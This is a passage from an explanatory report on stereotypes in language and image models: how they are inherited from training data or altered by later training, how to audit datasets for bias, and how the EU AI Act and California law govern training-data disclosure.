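*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapted a psychological test, analysed the results trial by trial, and found a structured association in some models and no measurable association in others. The paper treats both results as informative but warns that neutral-seeming answers don't prove the absence of bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces some implicit biases, so the same model can produce different results depending on how a developer runs it.

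Later training is a plausible reason so many models favour women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that models with a stronger preference for women also tended to have a stronger preference for Black candidates, as would be expected if developers had trained them to avoid discriminating against either group. But the models also differ in their training text, so the correlation doesn't establish that later training is the cause.

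A model can score female candidates higher for most jobs and still show the stereotypes that Bai and colleagues found, for example by recommending Julia for the wedding workshop.

### Stereotypes in everyday decisions

Developers know that researchers will test for bias in hiring. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues looked for bias in ordinary activities such as shopping and childcare, because people now delegate such decisions to AI agents. They used GPT-5.4 to write scenarios based on an American survey of how people spend their time, each with two reasonable actions. The model then played 20 invented people from each group, each with a name, background and personality, and chose an action for each person.

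The researchers tested 804 combinations of an activity with race, gender identity or political ideology, and kept 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In one, women were more likely than men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. In another, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In almost half the scenarios, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice.

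The researchers were searching for differences and could rewrite a failed scenario up to three times, so the figure of 506 is not a rate of bias. Four attempts at p < 0.05 give about a 19% chance of at least one false positive, so chance alone could have produced roughly 150 cases from 804 combinations, far fewer than the researchers found. When they repeated 306 scenarios with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in the same order in 92.8% and 94.1% of them, respectively.

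This agreement between models is limited evidence of a shared stereotype, because the researchers reused the same characters. If the descriptions made the women more cautious, any model that followed them would choose the siren more often for women, even without a stereotype of its own. The study documents biased output under role-play instructions, but it did not test whether the models inherited that bias, since it did not examine training data or earlier versions of the models.

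Five hundred Americans then judged which of two cases more urgently needed review, making 8,010 choices. They agreed only 52.9% of the time on repeated pairs, and gave cases about gender identity the lowest priority. One participant objected that the doorbell case portrayed women as scared, while another thought it "definitely fits". Training on human judgements has the same problem, since judges who find a stereotype realistic won't mark it down.

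### Before and after later training

Comparing versions of one model gives more direct evidence of what later training does. Gadhia had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the person's gender. The odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high as in the pretrained version after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences, and 3.14 times after training on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise the share of women in an occupation from 10% to 26%, or from 50% to 76%. The stories included more women after later training, but the occupations kept their stereotyped order, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women.

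The example answers used for fine-tuning don't explain the shift, since words for women were only 7.7% more common in them than words for men, and mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. Prompt wording may explain part of it, because the pretrained version received an unfinished first-person description to continue, while the later versions received an instruction to write about someone. This difference in prompts doesn't affect the further rise from 2.31 to 3.14, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish the size of that rise.

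Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, also examined the training text of an earlier OLMo model. Only 28 of 220 occupations occurred more often with words for women than with words for men. The pretrained model's output followed this pattern closely and slightly exaggerated it. Two versions that were trained further mentioned women more often but kept the stereotyped associations. This supports the view that the pretrained model inherited the pattern from its training text, although the comparison with the later versions again used different prompts. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that instruction tuning similarly raised the level of expertise in the answers without changing the ranking of demographic groups much.

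Later training can strengthen an association while making a model less likely to agree with explicit statements of it. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave matched prompts to Llama 3 70B before and after this training. The model's agreement with explicit statements linking "black" to negative things fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when it had to pair words with "black" or "white", the share of biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random pairing would give 50%.

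Experiments on a smaller Llama 3 model suggested a reason. After later training, the model tended to represent "black" and "white" as colours, which may have kept it from applying what it had learned about racism. When the researchers replaced its internal values for the two words with values from a prompt about race, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, only 38.5% of the larger model's answers were biased, below the level expected by chance. The explanation may not carry over to gender, because "boy" and "girl" have no comparable second meaning. It also fits poorly with the Dutch study, in which naming people's ethnic background strengthened the bias.

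*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* most directly connects the training text, the pretrained model and later versions. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in a stereotyped word, and measured which sentence a model assigned a higher probability. They also computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the relevant words in samples of the model's training text. Models tended to favour the sentence whose words were more strongly associated in the text, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent before training, appeared within the first 2,000 steps, and largely survived later training in OLMo 2.

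The researchers tested whether later training had replaced the associations. They disrupted the word that named a group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence, then restored the original internal values at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference returned. Values from the pretrained version restored the preference in the later version about as well as the later version's own values did, and the reverse was also true. Later training did change the strength of some preferences. Stereotypes about professions became 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7% stronger in Qwen 2.5, but 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

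This is good evidence that stereotypes from pretraining can survive later training. However, the experiments on internal values used models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and sentence probabilities are not the same as answers to users. The paper goes too far in concluding that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining. The models had received ordinary later training, not training designed to remove these associations.

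### Separating the possible causes

Researchers can isolate the effect of later training by giving every version of a model the same unfinished sentence, such as "The nurse picked up the phone because", and comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she". This avoids the change of prompt that affected the OLMo studies. They can isolate the effect of the prompt by using a single version of the model and varying the wording, the order of the names, and whether the model may decline to choose.

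Separating the effects of the pretraining text from those of later training requires a crossed experiment. Researchers would pretrain two models on different texts, for example one with its gendered words balanced, then train one copy of each model with one later method and a second copy with another. A stereotype that depends mainly on the pretraining text is inherited, while one that depends mainly on the later training was produced at that stage. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that pretraining was the leading cause of cognitive biases in language models, but this may not hold for social stereotypes.

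Researchers can afford to run this experiment on small models, but outsiders can't run it on models such as GPT-5.4 because they don't have the training text or the pretrained version.

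## How to audit a training set

Many training sets are public, so outside researchers can audit them, and companies can audit their own. It makes sense to begin with the labels and sources, because a few people can check those without classifying anybody by gender or race. Later steps require classifying thousands or even millions of people this way, which is the least reliable part of an audit.

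### Labels and filters

An auditor first reads the whole list of labels, with their definitions and synonyms, and asks whether each label could insult someone and whether an example could show that it applies. Two people should rate the list separately, since their disagreements show how much the result depends on the reviewer. The auditor then counts the rejected labels and records the reason for each. ImageNet's team rejected most of its categories for people this way. The list doesn't show what examples are filed under each label, so an auditor should also look at a random sample of pictures for each label that passes.

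Text collections have no labels, but their makers usually filter web pages with word lists and other rules, which an auditor can read in the same way. For example, a rule that drops every page containing the word "lesbian" would remove some pornography, but also much of what lesbians write about their own lives. It helps to measure the share of pages each rule removes and to read a sample of the removed pages. Few developers keep those pages, so this check is often possible only while they are building the dataset.

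### Origin and consent

For each item, an auditor checks where it came from, when and on what terms the dataset's makers collected it, and whether the people in it consented. The auditor then reports the share of items with a traceable source, the share with a record of consent, and a breakdown by country and language. A photographer's licence doesn't count as consent from the person in the picture.

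A dataset's origin includes any model used to select its contents. LAION-400M's makers used CLIP to discard web pictures that did not match their captions well enough, so CLIP's own associations may have affected which pictures got in. An auditor can't detect this by counting the pictures that remain and would need a sample of the discarded ones.

Some datasets also change after release. LAION distributes web addresses instead of pictures, so anyone who repeats the audit by Girrbach and colleagues will find fewer pictures than they did. The missing pictures may differ from the rest, because some people will have taken theirs down on purpose.

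### Instructions to annotators

The same picture can get a different label if the question changes, so an auditor needs the exact instructions, the possible answers, the default answer, the pay and the time allowed. Luccioni and Crawford cite a study by Tsipras and colleagues of how such design choices affected ImageNet. ImageNet's creators told workers to ignore other objects in a picture when checking a label, so many pictures fit several labels.

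The usual measure of how consistently people apply labels is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 people, and each labels 70 people White and 30 not White. By chance, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of people, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

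Kappa can't detect a stereotype that all the annotators share, such as an idea of what a philanthropist looks like. An auditor can look for such a stereotype by giving a sample of the pictures to annotators from another country, or by asking the original annotators an open question, such as what they would call the person in the picture.

### Counting who is represented

To find out whether a dataset under-represents women or people with dark skin, someone has to label the people in it by gender and by race or skin colour. An auditor therefore has to infer who people are from photographs, which is what ImageNet's critics object to. In a large dataset, software has to do most of the labelling, and it may have biases of its own.

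*Auditing ImageNet* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2019) was an early attempt to count the people in ImageNet automatically, using models that estimate a face's apparent age and gender. In ImageNet-1K, 41.62% of the faces appeared female and only 1.71% appeared to be over 60. Males aged 15 to 29 were the largest group, at 27.11%. Dulhanty and Wong warned that their models did not work equally well for every combination of age, gender and skin colour, so the counts were biased too.

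Even a fairly small difference in error rates can matter. Suppose a model labels 10% of women as men but only 2% of men as women. If women make up 45% of the faces, it will report 0.90 × 45% + 0.02 × 55% = 41.6%. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct this with

p = (m − f) / (s − f),

where m is the reported share of women, s is the share of women whom the model labels correctly, and f is the share of men whom it labels as women. In the example, (0.416 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) gives back 0.45. The correction works only if someone has measured s and f on similar pictures, and a model's errors on clear portraits may be quite unlike its errors on small, blurred faces in a crowd.

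### How reliable the LAION-400M labels are

Girrbach and colleagues checked their labels for LAION-400M at several stages. One annotator looked at 200 pictures to see whether the software had drawn a box around each person. The software was correct in 82.5% of the pictures. In 10% it had also drawn a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone.

Girrbach and colleagues' gender classifier was right for 97.2% of the pictures held back for testing. This figure overstates the classifier's accuracy, because nearly all of those were pictures on which three other models had already agreed, which leaves out the hard cases. On two datasets labelled by other researchers, it was right 95% and 90% of the time, though Girrbach's team suspects that some of the second dataset's labels are wrong. The race and ethnicity classifier was right for 87.4% of its test pictures,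 which the team had selected in much the same way.

In the most informative check, two people labelled 648 pictures, chosen to cover all the gender and race labels, without relying on the classifier's answers. For race and ethnicity, the average kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and the humans, and 0.654 between the two humans. The classifier agreed with a person about as well as another person did, but this doesn't make its labels correct. It suggests that people's views of a stranger's race differ so much that there is often no single right answer. With only two annotators, 0.654 is a rough estimate of how much people in general agree.

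On race, annotators and the classifier disagreed mostly about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. An audit is therefore more reliable for broad contrasts than for differences between groups that are easily confused. On gender, they disagreed only about whether it was clear, never about whether someone was male or female. The classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

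Leaving out uncertain cases does not solve the problem. When Girrbach and colleagues kept only the race labels with high scores, the proportion of White people rose, evidently because the classifier was less certain about people who weren't White.

### How labelling errors affect a finding

Girrbach and colleagues found that the share of people labeled Middle Eastern roughly tripled among pictures with crime-related captions, the largest association they reported. "Middle Eastern" is also one of the labels people disagree on most. Labeling errors could make the association look larger or smaller than it is, depending on where they occur. The next table compares two invented datasets. In both, the classifier correctly labels 80% of Middle Eastern people.

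| | Real association, even errors | No association, uneven errors |
|---|---|---|
| True Middle Eastern share, all pictures | 2% | 2% |
| True Middle Eastern share, crime-related captions | 6% | 2% |
| Other people mislabelled as Middle Eastern, all pictures | 2% | 2% |
| Other people mislabelled as Middle Eastern, crime-related captions | 2% | 5% |
| Measured share, all pictures | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Measured share, crime-related captions | 6.7% | 6.5% |
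| Measured relative change | +88% | +83% |

In the first dataset, the true share triples, an increase of 200%, but errors that are equally common everywhere reduce the measured increase to 88%. In the second, the true share does not increase, but the classifier makes more errors in the crime-related pictures, so the measured increase is 83%. This could happen if the classifier had learned to use clothing or surroundings common in news photographs.

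The two cases produce almost the same results, so an auditor has to measure the classifier's errors separately on pictures with crime-related captions. The 648 pictures covered each race label, but Girrbach and colleagues did not choose them by caption, so this check can't rule out the second case. Testing the classifier on a few hundred labelled pictures with crime-related captions could rule it out.

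### The ethics of labelling people

An audit's labels can be harmful as well as inaccurate. A table of the perceived race of people in nearly 200 million image boxes could help someone build a system for sorting strangers by race. It could also hurt people who find themselves mislabeled in it. Girrbach and colleagues share their labels only on request, with people who acknowledge these concerns. ImageNet's team withheld its labels entirely.

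A reasonable compromise is to publish totals for each group, restrict access to the individual labels, and let other researchers check a sample. Auditors should also mark the labels as descriptions of appearance and let annotators answer "unclear". These measures don't help people whose gender or ethnicity is missing from the list of answers. Girrbach and colleagues' list, for instance, has no label for non-binary or Indigenous people.

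### Datasets with self-reported attributes

Facebook's Casual Conversations (2021) has videos of 3,011 people who stated their own age and gender, but trained annotators labelled their skin tone. Sony AI went further with its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE, 2025), which has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants were paid, reported attributes such as their age, pronouns and ancestry, and can withdraw their consent.

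| | LAION-400M labels | Casual Conversations | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 199.9 million boxes | 3,011 people | 1,981 people |
| Source of gender information | Classifier | Participants | Participants (pronouns) |
| Source of race or skin colour information | Classifier | Annotators | Participants |
| Consent of the people shown | Not sought | Given | Given, and can be withdrawn |

Both consent-based datasets are far too small to train a general image model, and their makers intended them for testing. They can still improve an audit of web pictures. An auditor can run a gender classifier on the datasets' participants, whose gender is known, and use the results to estimate s and f in the correction formula. But the participants knew the pictures were for a dataset, so the classifier's error rates may differ on web pictures.

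Whether to use self-reported attributes or labels of appearance depends on what the audit is meant to find out. Auditors need labels of appearance to study how a model reacts to the way people look, because someone whom strangers take to be Middle Eastern can be harmed by a model that links Middle Eastern faces with crime, whatever that person's ancestry. If auditors want to know whether a dataset includes people from a particular community, they need to ask the people in it how they identify.

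### From raw counts to a finding

Once the people in the pictures are labeled by group, an auditor can count how often each group occurs with each word. Suppose a collection has a million captioned pictures of one person each, 450,000 of women and 550,000 of men, and 2,000 of the captions contain the word "nurse".

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 450,000 (45%) | 550,000 (55%) |
| Captions with "nurse" | 1,500 (75%) | 500 (25%) |
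| Relative change in share | +67% | −55% |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | 0.51 | −0.79 |

The relative change for women is 75/45 − 1. PMI is the natural logarithm of the same ratio, ln(75/45), so the two measures contain the same information. Both have a ceiling that depends on the group's initial share. Women start at 45%, so their share can't rise by more than 122%, whereas the share of a group that starts at 2% could rise by 4,900%. The increases for Middle Eastern people and for men in LAION-400M's crime-related captions therefore don't show which association is stronger. An odds ratio has no ceiling. There are three women for every man among the nurses, compared with 0.82 in the whole collection, so the odds ratio is 3.7.

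With 2,000 captions, the margin of error on the 75% is only about two percentage points, compared with about 19 for 20 captions. The larger risk is that the count is misleading, so the auditor should look at the pictures. For example, 600 of them might be copies of one stock photograph of a woman, and another 300 might be adverts for nurse costumes, all modelled by women.

| "Nurse" captions counted | Women | Men | Women's share | Relative change |
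|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,500 | 500 | 75% | +67% |
| With the stock photograph counted once | 901 | 500 | 64% | +43% |
| Also without the costume adverts | 601 | 500 | 55% | +21% |

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. A model trained on the collection learns from every copy and every advert, so the first row is the best guide to what it will learn. The last row better describes how the collection shows people who work as nurses. The adverts also matter because they link nursing with sexualised pictures of women, which a count of women and men doesn't reveal.

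The choice of baseline can reverse the result. If women appear in 75% of a collection's pictures captioned "nurse" and 45% of all its pictures, they are overrepresented among the nurses compared with the whole collection, but underrepresented compared with American nurses, nearly nine in ten of whom are women. A complete finding would give both percentages and explain the difference between them, for example by reporting that one repeated photograph and a group of costume adverts account for about two-thirds of it.

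The same arithmetic works for text, where the auditor counts how often "nurse" occurs within a few words of "she" or "he". In both cases it misses anything the auditor didn't think to count. It also misses indirect associations, like the one that brings "receptionist" close to "softball" in an embedding. But counting everything produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 2,000 words at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 100 of them.

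### Tests on a trained model

Counts show what a model could learn from a dataset. To find out what it does learn, an auditor can train several small models on the original data and several on an altered copy, such as one without the costume adverts, then test both groups. The experiments with gender-balanced text used this approach. The tests should resemble the way people will use the finished system.

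Auditors usually compare large models that already exist, because training new ones for an audit is too expensive. Girrbach and colleagues cite two such comparisons, by Al Sahili and colleagues and by Birhane and colleagues, which found more bias in models trained on LAION's collection of two billion pictures than in models trained on LAION-400M. For example, models trained on the larger collection were more likely to label Black and Latino men "criminal". These findings are evidence against the hope that a larger dataset will be more balanced. However, the two collections differ in content as well as size, so the comparisons don't show which difference caused the increase in bias.

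A model test can also miss an association that is present in the data, because the model may not have learned it yet or may show it only with a different prompt. An auditor who finds a harmful pattern in the counts should therefore report it even if the tests don't detect it.

### Keeping track of versions

An audit applies to one version of a dataset, and popular datasets have many. Luccioni and Crawford count five official versions of ImageNet and at least four that other people made. TensorFlow Datasets, a widely used library, contained 25 versions. A well-known leaderboard listed results for all the versions together, which made it hard to tell which version a model was trained on.

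After a correction, the owners should give the dataset a new version number, publish a list of the changes and withdraw the old copy. They should also publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the files, which changes if anyone alters them. Developers can then report the checksum to identify exactly which version they used. The owners also need to search the new version for copies of whatever they deleted, because a picture removed from one category can remain in another.

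If some of the deleted pictures are voyeuristic, the dataset's owners can publish codes calculated from the pictures instead of their web addresses, so that others can find and delete their own copies.

The measure of success is the share of new models trained on the corrected version. Luccioni and Crawford counted one in 20 for ImageNet. Owners of models trained on the old version have to test and retrain them separately.

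### Documentation

Much of this work would be easier if a dataset's makers had written down what they did. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a datasheet for each dataset, like the one that describes an electronic component's characteristics and limits. The makers would answer questions about why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes a similar document for text, covering which varieties of a language a dataset includes, who wrote or spoke it, and who annotated it.

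To complete a datasheet for ImageNet, its makers would have had to say whether the people in the pictures had agreed to the use of their images. They could still have missed that a photo cannot show whether someone is a "philanthropist", because makers can document only the assumptions they recognise.

Popular datasets are more likely to be fully documented. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 datasets on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded, 86% had every recommended documentation section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, where a warning about bias would go, typically had the least content.

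Models are no better documented. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, the model equivalent of a datasheet. The analysis also found little consistency in what the cards contained.

### Searching large text collections

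A collection of several trillion words is too large for anyone to read, but software can search it. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced tools for counting and searching, and applied them to ten collections used to train language models. About half the documents in two of them, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates, so repeated stock photographs like the one in the nurse example are a realistic concern.

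*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) made it possible to count a phrase of any length in collections of up to five trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The software prepares a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so all the places where "the nurse said she" occurs are next to each other. To find the first one, the software looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. This takes about 43 steps for five trillion positions. A second search finds the last occurrence, and the count is the number of entries from the first to the last.

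With a phrase-search tool, an auditor can compare the counts of "the nurse said she" and "the nurse said he" in a fraction of a second. But exact phrases are a small part of the evidence. The search misses "the nurse, who was tired, said she", and it also counts sentences in which "she" refers to someone else. These tools are best for finding documents to read and for checking a suspicion about particular words. To measure associations between words that appear within several words of each other, an auditor still needs to process the whole text or a random sample.

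Such tools work only on text that someone has made available for searching. The developers of most leading commercial models keep their training data secret, so outsiders can test those models but can't carry out most of the steps in an audit. The law increasingly determines whether anyone has to inspect the data or tell the public about it.

### Data governance under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for selecting job applicants, to examine their training data for bias. Under Article 10, they must look for biases likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take steps to detect, prevent and correct them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and, as far as possible, free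 of errors.

These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start that August, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Data governance for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Data governance for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

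The amendment left the main requirements of Article 10 unchanged. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its developer significantly changes its design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Developers therefore have no agreed test of what "sufficiently representative" means. A standard would have to settle some of the questions from the nurse example, such as which baseline to use.

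The duties fall on the developer of the finished system, who may have inherited a bias from someone else's data. The amended Act requires suppliers of components to give that developer the information and technical access needed to comply. But it exempts components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A word embedding or a network pretrained on ImageNet would probably be exempt if it had such a licence. The developer of a hiring system built on one would then be responsible for biases in training data that the supplier has no duty to describe.

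### Sensitive data for detecting bias

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin and health but not gender. This makes it legally risky for a company to record people's race, even to check whether its system discriminates. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to developers of other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use them.

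Organisations may process such data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also protect the data, prevent other parties from accessing it, record why it was necessary, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities called for the "strictly necessary" condition in January 2026.

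The conditions protect people from the misuse that worried ImageNet's team, but they also make audits harder to check. If no other party is allowed to access the race labels, an independent researcher may be unable to verify a company's finding that its data are balanced. Once the company has deleted the labels, it can't use them to test the next version of the dataset. Outside the high-risk systems, Article 4a permits this kind of audit but doesn't require it.

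### Public summaries of training data

Article 53 of the Act separately requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of the content used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the requirement covers open-source models, and developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers of these older models may leave out information they can't reasonably retrieve, but must state and justify the gaps.

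The summary has to follow a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". The template covers general information about the model and its data, a list of data sources, and how the developer respected copyright and removed illegal content. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights over their work and personal data. Even a complete list of sources would not show an auditor how often "nurse" occurs near "she", though it might show which public collections to search.

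In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues looked for published summaries and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They then scored the five documents on up to 242 points, for transparency and for usefulness to the public. The Swiss project Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. In it, Microsoft answered a question about training data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

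These scores measure how well a developer completed the form more than how much the public learned. Bria AI got 87% and 95% after saying it had used only licensed data, for which the template asks for few details. One person scored each document and a second checked the result, so their complete agreement is weak evidence that others would give the same scores.

The training-data summary for Bielik, a Polish language model, shows how inherited data can go undisclosed. The Polish team described Bielik as a fine-tuned version of a model from Mistral, which had published no summary. Readers could learn what data the team had added, but not what Mistral had used for pretraining.

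Enforcement began after that survey. The EU's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

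California's AB 2013 similarly requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI asked a federal appeals court on 18 November to stop the state from enforcing the law against it, and that the court had not published a decision ten days later.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that summaries of a dataset's contents won't make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind it stay hidden. ImageNet's history supports this. Its makers disclosed from the start that the categories came from WordNet and the pictures from search engines, which is roughly what such a summary would include. Critics also needed the list of labels, the pictures and an account of what the workers had been asked to do to see why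 a sleeping passenger had been labelled a "snob".
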